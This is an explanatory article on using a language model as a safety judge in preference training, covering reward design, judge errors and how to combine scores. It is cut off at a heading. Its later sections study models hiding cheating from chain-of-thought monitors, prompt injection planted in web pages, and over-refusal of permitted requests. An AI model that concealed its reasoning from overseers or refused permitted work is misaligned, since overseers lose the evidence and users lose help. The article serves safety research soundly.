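# Using a general-purpose model as the safety judge in a reward pipeline

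## How a safety judge fits into automated preference training

In preference training, developers train a language model to favour responses that rate well over responses that rate badly. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters read pairs of responses and mark the better one. In automated preference training, another model does some or all of the rating. That model acts as a safety judge when it reads a prompt and a response and returns a verdict on whether the response is harmful.

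Developers use a model as the safety judge mostly to save money and time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labelling by a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. Mistakes in human labels can also be expensive to fix. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe raters of conversations about self-harm who favoured answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often means collecting labels again, whereas a developer using a model judge can rewrite its instructions and rerun it.

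### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt asks how thieves steal cars that start without a key. The policy model, which is the language model being trained, answers it eight times. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ. Say three refuse, four explain the weakness in general terms and tell owners how to guard against it, and one lists equipment and steps that a thief could follow. Real runs repeat this many times. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every training step, or 76,800 responses over a 300-step run.

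To sort these responses, the judge needs a content policy, a set of written rules for which outputs count as unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI policy that permits broad overviews of car thieves' commonly known methods but prohibits highly actionable help. Under that policy, seven of the eight responses are safe.

The safety judge can be either a general-purpose language model working from instructions alone (a general judge) or a classifier trained on labelled examples (a dedicated classifier). For example, GPT-4o-mini acts as a general judge when a developer asks it whether a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of dedicated classifiers trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The team had general-purpose Qwen models vote on labels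 for the unlabelled part of that data, so the two kinds of judge are not fully independent.

A training algorithm needs the judge's verdict as either a preference pair or a number. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In this example, the general explanation is marked as better than the thief's instructions. Developers collect many thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, which reads a single response and returns a number. It might return 2.1 for the explanation and −3.4 for the instructions. The policy model is then trained with the reward model instead of the judge, and the reward model has learned to reproduce the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. A shorter route skips the reward model and uses the judge's own output as the number, for instance its probability that the response is harmless. Developers usually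 add a second score for helpfulness, since a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless.

The last step updates the policy model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy model, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of the eight responses to the same prompt. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

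If the judge passes seven responses and flags the thief's instructions, training makes the model less likely to produce those instructions. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Before training a model against Qwen3Guard with a related algorithm, the Qwen Team therefore discarded every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe.

### The judge's errors

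The judge can make two kinds of error on the car question. It can rate the thief's instructions as safe, which is a missed harm (a false negative), or rate the general explanation as unsafe, which is a false alarm (a false positive).

Two rates summarise these errors over many responses. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. A judge might read 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and flag 90, of which 80 are harmful. Its recall is then 80%, because it missed 20 harmful responses, and its precision is about 89%, because 10 of its 90 flags were false alarms. A developer can usually raise one rate by accepting a drop in the other. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Counting controversial responses as unsafe catches more harm but causes more false alarms.

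A safety judge may make more errors in one direction than the other. Jev, a commercial judge, returns only the probability of an answer to a fixed question. Lee and colleagues found that, on one human-labelled test set, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. Its confident flags therefore had perfect precision, and checking that measure alone would have missed the harmful responses it passed.

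Both rates also depend on whose rules the labels follow. The Qwen Team compared classifiers across public test sets and found that WildGuard, an open classifier, matched the labels in one set well but was far too strict for another. Part of that difference comes from disagreement about what counts as harm, which would remain even if the judge interpreted text more accurately.

### Where the method came from

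*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described the first attempt at this kind of training. In the first, supervised stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and a second model learned from the rewrites. In the next stage, a separate "feedback model" acted as the safety judge, choosing the less harmful of two responses sampled for a prompt written to provoke harm.

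The feedback model chose between two responses by answering a multiple-choice question. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, followed by the conversation, one of 16 written principles, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers computed the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) as the next piece of text, scaled them to sum to one, and used the result as the label. A close call might therefore enter the data as 0.6 against 0.4. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities fairly closely matched how often the model was right.

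When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before judging, it typically ended by naming a winner, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policy models trained on these labels drifted towards extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

The researchers then mixed 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it. People no longer labelled harm, but they still labelled helpfulness, and the researchers chose the principles themselves, in what they admit was an ad hoc way.

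Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless, but the older models were trained on human labels collected when workers tended to reward evasion. Bai and colleagues say the change of instructions probably lowered the older models' scores.

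Lee and colleagues, at Google, ran the more direct test of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their labeller was an "off-the-shelf" language model, not fine-tuned for labelling, so it was a general judge in the sense above. It saw each pair in both orders, because the order affected its choice, and the researchers averaged the two results. On a dialogue task about harmlessness, human evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after RLAIF, 76% after RLHF, and 64% for the starting model. That is good evidence that machine labels can replace human ones on this task. The test didn't measure how useful the responses were, since the evaluators marked each one only as harmless or harmful, and a bland refusal would have counted as harmless.

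The same paper introduced a shorter route, direct RLAIF, in which the labeller scores each response from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model in between. This was meant to avoid staleness, which occurs when a reward model trained on the policy model's early responses grows less reliable as the policy model moves away from them. The experiments with direct RLAIF covered summarisation and helpful dialogue but not harmlessness, so the version closest to a safety judge inside a reward had no safety results at that point.

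Later work made the judge's task more specific. Mu and colleagues objected that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to define harm, and they replaced it with detailed rules that a language model checks one at a time. Yuan and colleagues, whose method OpenAI used for GPT-5, replaced a yes-or-no verdict with a safety score between 0 and 1 that is lower for more severe violations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same shift across the field, from pairwise preferences to evaluation and then to rewards based on written rubrics. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats all of these methods as substituting a model's preference for a person's. If so, it matters how closely the two agree and how later training handles their disagreements.

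### Filter, evaluation and reward

The answer to that last question depends on where the pipeline uses the judge. Qwen3Guard is a convenient example because its developers had to consider three positions for it.

A judge used as a filter screens what a finished model sends to users. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so that the surrounding system can interrupt an answer partway. Such a judge has to be fast and work from partial text. When it misses a harm, one bad output reaches one user. Other users may exploit the same gap, which can be serious, but the miss doesn't change the model itself, and the developer can close the gap by changing the filter.

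In an evaluation, a judge grades a model's responses, and its errors distort the reported figure, sometimes by a surprising amount. After the Qwen Team trained a small model for safety and helpfulness together, a general judge rated 86.5% of its responses to the test prompts safe, while WildGuard rated 98.1% safe. Without human labels, we can't tell which figure is more accurate. But neither judge's ratings were used to train a model, so the errors could only mislead people about the model's safety and affect the decisions they based on it. The team did not use Qwen3Guard in this evaluation. The model had just been trained to score well with Qwen3Guard, and would have done so whether or not it had become safer.

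A reward is different because the judge's verdict changes the model. In the example of the eight responses about stealing cars, if the judge misses the harm in the thief's instructions, all eight tie on safety. If the reward also includes a helpfulness score, the instructions may well rank first, since they answer the question most fully. The update then makes the policy model more likely to write that kind of answer, and because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt, its answers to other questions can change too. The next round of sampling contains more such answers, and the judge passes those as well. If the judge instead correctly flags seven harmful responses and misses the eighth, only the eighth scores above average, so the update reinforces that response alone.

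Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this loop with judges that check mathematical answers rather than safety. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy model produces it and the judge rewards it, and the rate of rewarded responses rises as the pattern takes hold. A kind of harm that the policy model never writes therefore cannot grow, even if the judge would miss it. Harm that the model writes and the judge misses does not always grow either. In the eleven runs that Lee and colleagues trained on Jev's probabilities, the amount of confidently passed harm fell, at least according to their main reference judge. If a harmful pattern takes hold, though, the repair is harder than it is for a filter. Replacing the judge stops further reinforcement but leaves the pattern in the policy model's parameters, so the developer has to train it out or go back to an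 earlier copy.

A false alarm in a filter withholds one good answer, but in a reward it pushes the policy model towards over-refusal, where it declines requests it should answer. Anthropic had seen this with human raters before it tried a judge. According to Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

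Test results are also a weaker guide to a judge's performance in a reward pipeline than in a filter. A filter's miss rate on a sample of real traffic is a reasonable forecast as long as the traffic stays much the same. In a reward pipeline, the responses change at every training step, toward those the judge scores highly. Lee and colleagues make this objection to earlier tests of judges like Jev. Those tests used a fixed set of outputs, so they could not have caught a failure that appears only once a policy model trains against the judge.

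## Deciding what the judge is asked and what it sees

A developer can ask a general judge one broad question, such as whether a response is harmful, or many narrow ones whose answers a program combines. The broad question takes a single call and can catch harms that nobody thought to list. But it leaves the definition of harm to the judge, which is why Mu and colleagues objected to it. It also gives the developer little information about why a verdict was wrong.

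OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method uses narrow questions instead. In OpenAI's experience, language models were more accurate at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating a response against a long policy. This is an observation from 2024, not an experimental result, so a developer with a current model should check whether it still holds. The method's judge, called a grader, is still the most fully documented example of the approach.

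### The Rule Based Rewards grader

The grader uses two documents. One is a content policy, which in this case classifies users' requests rather than the model's responses. It covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and divides each area into categories. Under criminal advice, for example, a request for help with a crime and a request to summarise a news story about a crime belong to different categories.

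The other document, the behaviour policy, assigns a type of response to each category. The request for help with a crime should get a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. The news summary should get full compliance. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm should get a soft refusal, which declines but acknowledges how the person feels. Because the documents are separate, a developer can change how the model refuses without redefining the categories.

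The researchers then broke good and bad behaviour down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the response. "Refuses" is true if the response unambiguously states that the model cannot comply. "Judgmental" is true if the response criticises the user's request or values, and "complies" is true if it answers at least part of the request.

Whether most of these propositions should be true depends on the request and the kind of response wanted. For the request for help with a crime, "refuses" should be true and "complies" false, while the news summary needs the reverse. Advice to seek professional help counts against a hard refusal but is required in a soft one. Separate propositions also expose a response that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, because "refuses" and "complies" are both marked true. The apology might sway a judge asked only for an overall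 verdict.

Each proposition has its own prompt, with a description of the policies, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers used the probabilities that the grader assigned to those two tokens. Suppose the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. The probability that the proposition is true is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The word "yes" alone would not have distinguished this result from a near-certain one. The reward is a weighted sum of the propositions' probabilities.

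To tune the prompts, the researchers labelled 518 machine-written completions by hand: 268 for requests that the model should answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft ones. They ran a prompt over the set, looked at the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and repeated the cycle, often several times. This took far less human work than Sparrow, an earlier project that also broke behaviour into rules, for which people annotated more than 14,000 conversations.

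The accuracy of the answers depended heavily on the size of the grader. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy, all propositions | "Disallowed content" | "Refuses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

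The smallest grader's 7.4% accuracy on disallowed content is far below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get on yes-or-no answers. The small grader's 92.5% is also suspect. The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, which is what we would expect if the smallest grader answered "yes" to everything and the small one answered "no" to everything. In that case, the small grader caught no disallowed content and scored well only because such content was rare in the set. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened, but they are a good reason to look at recall as well as accuracy.

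Narrow questions can still be hard. The large grader was 99.6% accurate at judging whether a response used threatening language but only 82.9% accurate at judging whether it fully complied, which requires knowing whether the answer was complete and correct. All these figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same set they had used to tune the prompts. The figures also come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be.

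Mu and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model as the grader. It was fine-tuned on helpful conversations without safety training, and they chose it because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision. They don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful material, and some of that caution remains when the model only has to describe it.

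### An ambiguous medical question

Suppose a user asks, "How many of my sleeping tablets can I take tonight?" Most people who ask this want to sleep, but a few may be thinking of an overdose. A developer might start with this instruction:

> Read the conversation and the response. Is the response harmful? Answer yes or no.

A judge could reasonably flag a correct quotation from the medicine's leaflet, because pills and quantities sound risky. It could also pass the same quotation when the user had said earlier that they didn't want to wake up. The instruction settles neither case. A version with four propositions leaves less open:

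> Read the conversation, the response and the medicine's leaflet. Answer yes or no to each statement.
>
> 1. The response gives or endorses an amount above the leaflet's maximum.
> 2. The conversation contains a sign that the user may intend self-harm.
> 3. The response points the user to immediate help.
> 4. The response withholds the leaflet's ordinary dosing information.

The developer then writes rules that combine the answers. The response is unsafe if the answer to statement 1 is "yes", or if 2 is "yes" and 3 is "no". It is safe but over-refuses if 2 is "no" and 4 is "yes". When the judge gets a case wrong, the developer can see which statement it answered incorrectly.

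However, a response that told the user to wash the tablets down with whisky could still pass all four statements. Developers can add a statement about alcohol, and others as new cases turn up, but they can't foresee everything, so it makes sense to keep a broad question at the end as a catch-all and have a person read the responses that only that question flags.

### Choosing among a hundred rules

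As the list of rules grows, most of it becomes irrelevant to any given response. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare using the whole list to a judge applying every law, including traffic laws, to a cybercrime case. Picking a few rules at random risks missing the ones that matter, and a short fixed list can't cover varied data.

They solved this by selecting five rules for each pair of responses from a pool of 100. To build the pool, they had GPT-4 write 400 rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A language model can score each response from 0 to 1 on each rule. The selection favours rules on which the two scores differ most, with a bonus for rules close in meaning to the prompt. If two answers about the sleeping tablets score 0.9 and 0.2 on dosage but 0.9 and 0.8 on politeness, the dosage rule is more informative. Selection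 was meant to avoid scoring every rule for every pair, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which five to use.

In January 2025, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting labels had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, beating some far larger models. The method selects rules based on differences between two responses, so it is good at deciding which response is better but may fail to notice that neither is acceptable. For example, if both responses recommend a dangerous dose, they score equally badly on dosage, and the dosage rule may not be selected.

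### Judging one response or comparing two

A pairwise judge compares two responses, so it doesn't need a fixed standard. It can often tell which of two similar answers is safer even when it would give both the same score. But it usually picks a winner even when both responses are harmful, so a filter or a pass mark requires a separate verdict on each response.

The best argument for comparing pairs comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as a file browser or a payment service. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained small agents with a judge that compares trajectories, the full records of what an agent did. Suppose two agents read a web page containing a planted malicious instruction. One refuses at once, while the other follows the instruction, opens a sensitive page and then stops. Both leave the task undone,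 so a judge that scores each record separately can easily rate them equally, although the second agent took an unsafe step. The researchers preferred comparisons because a judge that reads both records side by side can reward the earlier refusal.

They sampled four trajectories for each task and had GPT-4o compare them in pairs, with a win worth 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each trajectory scored between 0 and 3. The number of comparisons rises quickly with group size, from six for four trajectories to 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen.

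Agarwal and colleagues also trained one of the agents, based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with a judge that read one trajectory at a time. This version refused 79% of the harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm, while the version trained with the pairwise judge refused 87%. In a second test, instructions planted in tool results misled the single-trajectory version 44% of the time and the pairwise version 33%. Some of this difference may be general caution, since the pairwise version also refused more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks (15% against 10%).

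The comparison also doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that pairwise preferences are essential. Their single-trajectory judge could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", so it couldn't distinguish a slightly unsafe trajectory from a badly unsafe one, whereas the pairwise judge's wins and ties added up to a ranking. A single-trajectory judge with a severity scale and instructions to penalise unsafe steps even if the agent later stopped might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

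The order of the two responses affects a pairwise judge's choice. In one training run, Agarwal and colleagues' judge chose the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons. They randomised the order, so the bias favoured no kind of trajectory on average, but it still added noise to individual rewards. Averaging over both orders, as in Google's RLAIF experiments, addresses this bias but requires twice as many judge calls.

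### Label, severity or probability

A judge that reads one response can return a label, a severity score or a probability. Severity and probability are easy to confuse. Suppose a response about the sleeping tablets gives the right dose but leaves out a minor warning that the policy requires. A judge could assign a 99% probability to a violation, even though the breach is trivial. Another response might hint at something very dangerous, but so vaguely that the judge puts the probability of a violation at 40%. If the reward uses probability alone, training will discourage the trivial breach much more strongly than the dangerous hint.

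A yes-or-no label is the easiest format to test, because people can label the same responses and count the disagreements. Yuan and colleagues used one for evaluation and required the grader to label borderline cases safe or unsafe. Their graded score for training mixes severity with certainty to some extent, since it gives 0 to both definite and severe violations. A graded score also lets the training algorithm distinguish between responses to one prompt when they all break the policy. However, the developer has to define the points on the scale, and human raters will probably agree less about a 0.4 than about a "yes".

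Reading probabilities from the "yes" and "no" tokens requires no extra computation, but these probabilities work best when the judge answers immediately. A judge that writes out its reasoning first tends to put almost all the probability on one answer, as Anthropic's researchers found with their feedback model.

Another way to handle an unreliable verdict is to run the judge more than once. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about safety policies. When choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers ran the judge several times on each one and kept the lowest score, because any single run might overlook a problem. If each run missed a given fault 20% of the time, and the misses were independent, three runs would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. In practice, the gain is smaller because runs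 of the same model miss some of the same faults.

Taking the lowest score also raises the false alarm rate. If each of three independent runs has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. That is acceptable when filtering examples, because a false alarm only discards a good example. In a reward, the same rule would push the policy model towards over-refusal.

### Scoring safety apart from helpfulness

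Guan and colleagues' judge gave each answer one overall rating for correctness, helpfulness and compliance with the policy. This is simple, and it helps the judge detect over-refusal, which it can recognise only by considering what the user needed. But that rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the three qualities, so an answer's great usefulness might offset a moderate policy violation without anyone noticing.

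Agarwal and colleagues' judge shows how the trade-off can go wrong in the other direction. The researchers instructed it to prefer helpful completion to refusal in borderline cases and told it that agents shouldn't refuse harmless tasks. One sample task was to summarize research on sound therapy. The judge ranked an agent that refused above two agents that gave general information with cautions, and below only an agent that found and read a research file. The researchers describe the refusal as the preferred way to fail, but that preference is hard to reconcile with the judge's instructions. A separate safety score would have shown whether the judge found the two general answers unsafe or merely poor.

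Yuan and colleagues used one model-based score for safety and another for helpfulness. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by declining clearly and offering useful alternatives. A score that counted every refusal as unhelpful would penalise the model for following the policy. In evaluation, they averaged helpfulness only over responses graded safe, because detailed criminal instructions may be very helpful to the person who wants them.

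Separate scores for safety and writing quality seem the better default for a safety judge. The developer can then measure how much harm the judge misses without writing quality affecting the result, and decide openly how to combine the two scores in the reward.

### What the judge reads

The judge needs the final answer, and it usually needs the prompt as well. Yuan and colleagues compare two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound, one worded neutrally and the other slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to decide whether to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. If the judge is asked whether the model read the user's intent correctly, it might approve of both responses. Under OpenAI's newer policy, the standard is instead whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the detailed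 answer is equally unsafe after either prompt.

Under the same policy, intent still matters when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm. The model should then refuse, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. The statement may come several turns before the final question, as with the user who didn't want to wake up. A judge shown only the last prompt and answer would miss it, so the judge should see the whole conversation unless its length makes that impractical.

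The policy text can also be too long. Guan and colleagues found OpenAI's full specification unwieldy, so for each prompt they supplied a short summary of every safety category and detailed rules only for the relevant one. This made reasoning models more likely to focus on the right category. The method needs a category label for each prompt, and a wrong label would give the judge the wrong detailed rules. Even when given the policy, a general-purpose judge may keep using its own definition of harm when the policy changes.

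Some pipelines also have a reference answer, or at least a note of what a good answer would do. Guan and colleagues often had a label for whether the model should refuse, comply or give a partial, safe answer. People had written some of these labels and models had written others, and some were wrong. The researchers therefore told the judge that "another AI determined" the label, and asked it to agree or disagree and give a reason. This guided the judge without forcing it to repeat a wrong label.

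A full reference answer is most useful for facts that the judge may not know, such as the maximum dose on a leaflet. For the rest of a response, the judge may mark down a safe answer for differing from the reference. A label or a short list of required facts allows more variation between answers.

### Whether the judge reads the chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This chain of thought can contain the best evidence of a bad intention. A model might write that the user wants reassurance, decide to leave out a dangerous drug interaction, and then produce an answer that looks fine. A judge could catch this by reading the reasoning, but if it saw only the answer, it would have to notice the omission.

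The argument against giving the judge access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning is that training would then change the reasoning as well. If the judge marks down responses whose chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's research, which found that rewarding particular kinds of reasoning could improve performance in the short run but didn't remove all misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent. If that happened, the developer would lose the evidence of cheating that the reasoning had provided.

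Guan and colleagues showed their judge the chain of thought when filtering examples for supervised fine-tuning, but not during reinforcement learning, to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. Filtering also favours reasoning that the judge scores highly, but it selects once from existing text, whereas reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every step and lets the model adapt. Yuan and colleagues' reward likewise used only the prompt and the final response.

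OpenAI now recommends more generally that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The rule is in the company's September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Its stated aim is to keep models from evading the monitors that read their reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues instead let their judge read the agents' plans and safety reasoning, which they say improved convergence in training and helped the judge work out what an agent intended. They give no figures for the benefit and did not test whether the reasoning remained an accurate guide to the agents' behaviour. Hiding the reasoning is less of a drawback with agents than with chatbots, because the judge can still read every tool call and its result. If a chatbot's reasoning is hidden, some deceptive answers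 will pass.

A developer who hides the reasoning from the judge can recover part of what is lost by having a separate monitor read it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions, and notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The monitor's findings have to stay out of the reward, because routinely lowering the scores of flagged responses would put the reasoning under training pressure again.

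Hiding the chain of thought from the judge is also difficult in practice, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier Claude models. OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning in some training runs for its own recent models. Its analysis found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly supports that conclusion. A developer should search the exact text sent to the judge for leaked reasoning before training begins and again during the run, since later code changes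 can reintroduce the leak.

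## Turning the safety verdict into a reward

A pipeline that scores safety and helpfulness separately has to give the training algorithm one number per response. Developers mostly use a weighted sum of the two scores, their product, or a veto. A veto keeps the helpfulness score unless the judge finds the response unsafe, in which case a low score replaces it. The choice of method matters most for responses that are both helpful and unsafe.

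### Four answers under three formulas

Consider four possible answers to the earlier question about stealing keyless cars. The first gives a thief usable steps, and the judge marks it unsafe. The second is a bare refusal. The third explains the weakness in general terms and tells owners how to protect their cars. The fourth also gives usable steps, but the judge wrongly marks it safe. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1. The helpfulness scorer ignores safety, so both harmful answers get h = 0.9.

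GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. The four products average 0.425 with a standard deviation of 0.349, so the harmful answer the judge missed has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.425) / 0.349 = 1.36. The table gives each reward with its advantage in brackets.

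| Answer | h | s | Product: h × s | Sum: h + 0.2s | Veto: −10 if unsafe, otherwise h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (−1.22) | 0.9 (0.39) | −10 (−1.73) |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 (−0.64) | 0.4 (−1.57) | 0.2 (0.50) |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 (0.50) | 0.8 (0.00) | 0.6 (0.58) |
| Harmful, missed | 0.9 | 1 (wrongly) | 0.9 (1.36) | 1.1 (1.18) | 0.9 (0.65) |

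All three formulas give the strongest reinforcement to the harmful answer the judge missed, so none of these ways of combining the scores can make up for the judge's mistake.

The sum's second problem is that its weight on safety is too small. The harmful answer that the judge caught scores 0.9 and the safe partial answer only 0.8, so training makes the harmful one more likely. A weight above 0.3 would put the safe partial answer ahead, and a weight above 0.7 would put even the bare refusal ahead. If h can't exceed 1, a weight above 1 guarantees that every answer with s = 1 scores higher than every answer with s = 0.

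A very large penalty also shrinks the differences between the other three answers' advantages. The −10 inflates the standard deviation so much that the bare refusal is reinforced almost as strongly as the useful safe answer. With a penalty of −1, the refusal's advantage would be 0.03 and the useful safe answer's would be 0.59.

This happens because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which keeps only their relative spacing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that when a group has two responses, a two-point lead in reward produces the same advantages as a one-point lead. They propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them up. This worked better than ordinary GRPO in their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, but they did not test it on safety.

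### Fitting the weights of a sum

In the example, the right weight was easy to find because h had a known range. A reward model's output usually has no fixed range, and a method with many propositions needs many weights. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method therefore fits the weights to data. Its total reward for a completion c to a prompt p is:

> R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

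R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Most of the φ terms give the grader's probability that a particular proposition is true. Five more give the probability that the completion belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The w terms are the weights.

To fit them, Mu and colleagues had a model write four completions for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the disallowed content. The behaviour policy says how the four should rank. The researchers then looked for weights that made the total reward reproduce that ranking, by minimising a hinge loss:

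> L(w) = the average, over all pairs, of max(0, 1 + R(worse completion) − R(better completion))

If the better completion scores 3.0 and the worse one 1.5, 1 + 1.5 − 3.0 is negative, so the loss is zero. If the worse one scores 2.8, the order is right but the gap is less than 1, so the loss is 0.8. If the worse one scores higher than the better one, the loss is greater than 1. Minimising the average loss therefore pushes the better completion at least one point ahead wherever possible. Each type of response has at most 23 φ terms, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

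A developer can also check such a reward before training with it. On held-out prompts, with the largest grader, an imperfect completion outranked the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for requests that deserved a hard refusal and 1.52% for permissible requests. With the smallest grader, the figure for permissible requests was 32.67%. These figures probably understate the true error rates. The researchers had used the same rules, among other filters, to confirm that each synthetic completion had its intended traits, so completions that confused the grader were less likely to get into the test.

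The researchers then trained three large models with PPO and compared them. The first learned from helpfulness data alone, the second also from human safety labels, and the third from the rule-based reward. Team members labelled the responses without knowing which model had written each one. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low when either one is low.

| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
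|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model had the best combined score (F1), and the safest model had the worst. The safest model gave no unsafe responses, but it refused about 15% of the permissible requests. In one published sample, it declines to discuss strategy for stealing a base in baseball. But F1 counts one percentage point of harmful output as no worse than one point of needless refusal, which is a value judgement. A developer worried about weapons advice could reasonably prefer the safest model.

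The helpfulness-only model also looks safer in this table than it was. People had labelled 283 of the prompts as permissible and only 70 as requests to refuse, so most of the prompts were unlikely to draw a harmful response. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the team's own grader rated 69% of the model's responses as free of disallowed content, against 96% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the model trained on human safety data. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from outside the project, ranked the three in the same order, but their scores were closer together overall, at 86%, 95% and 99%.

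The size of the weights affects how a model balances safety against over-refusal. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller model. In their automated evaluation, 94.5% of that model's responses were not unsafe and 93.7% were not over-refusing with fitted weights, compared with 98.6% and 87.7% with large hand-set weights.

Each reward that a developer adds competes with the others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. These weights balanced separate sets of training prompts, rather than combining two scores for the same response as in the car example. The researchers then added a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. With this reward weighted at 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28%, but the helpfulness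 score fell by 16% and safety fell too. Because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, the model also learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

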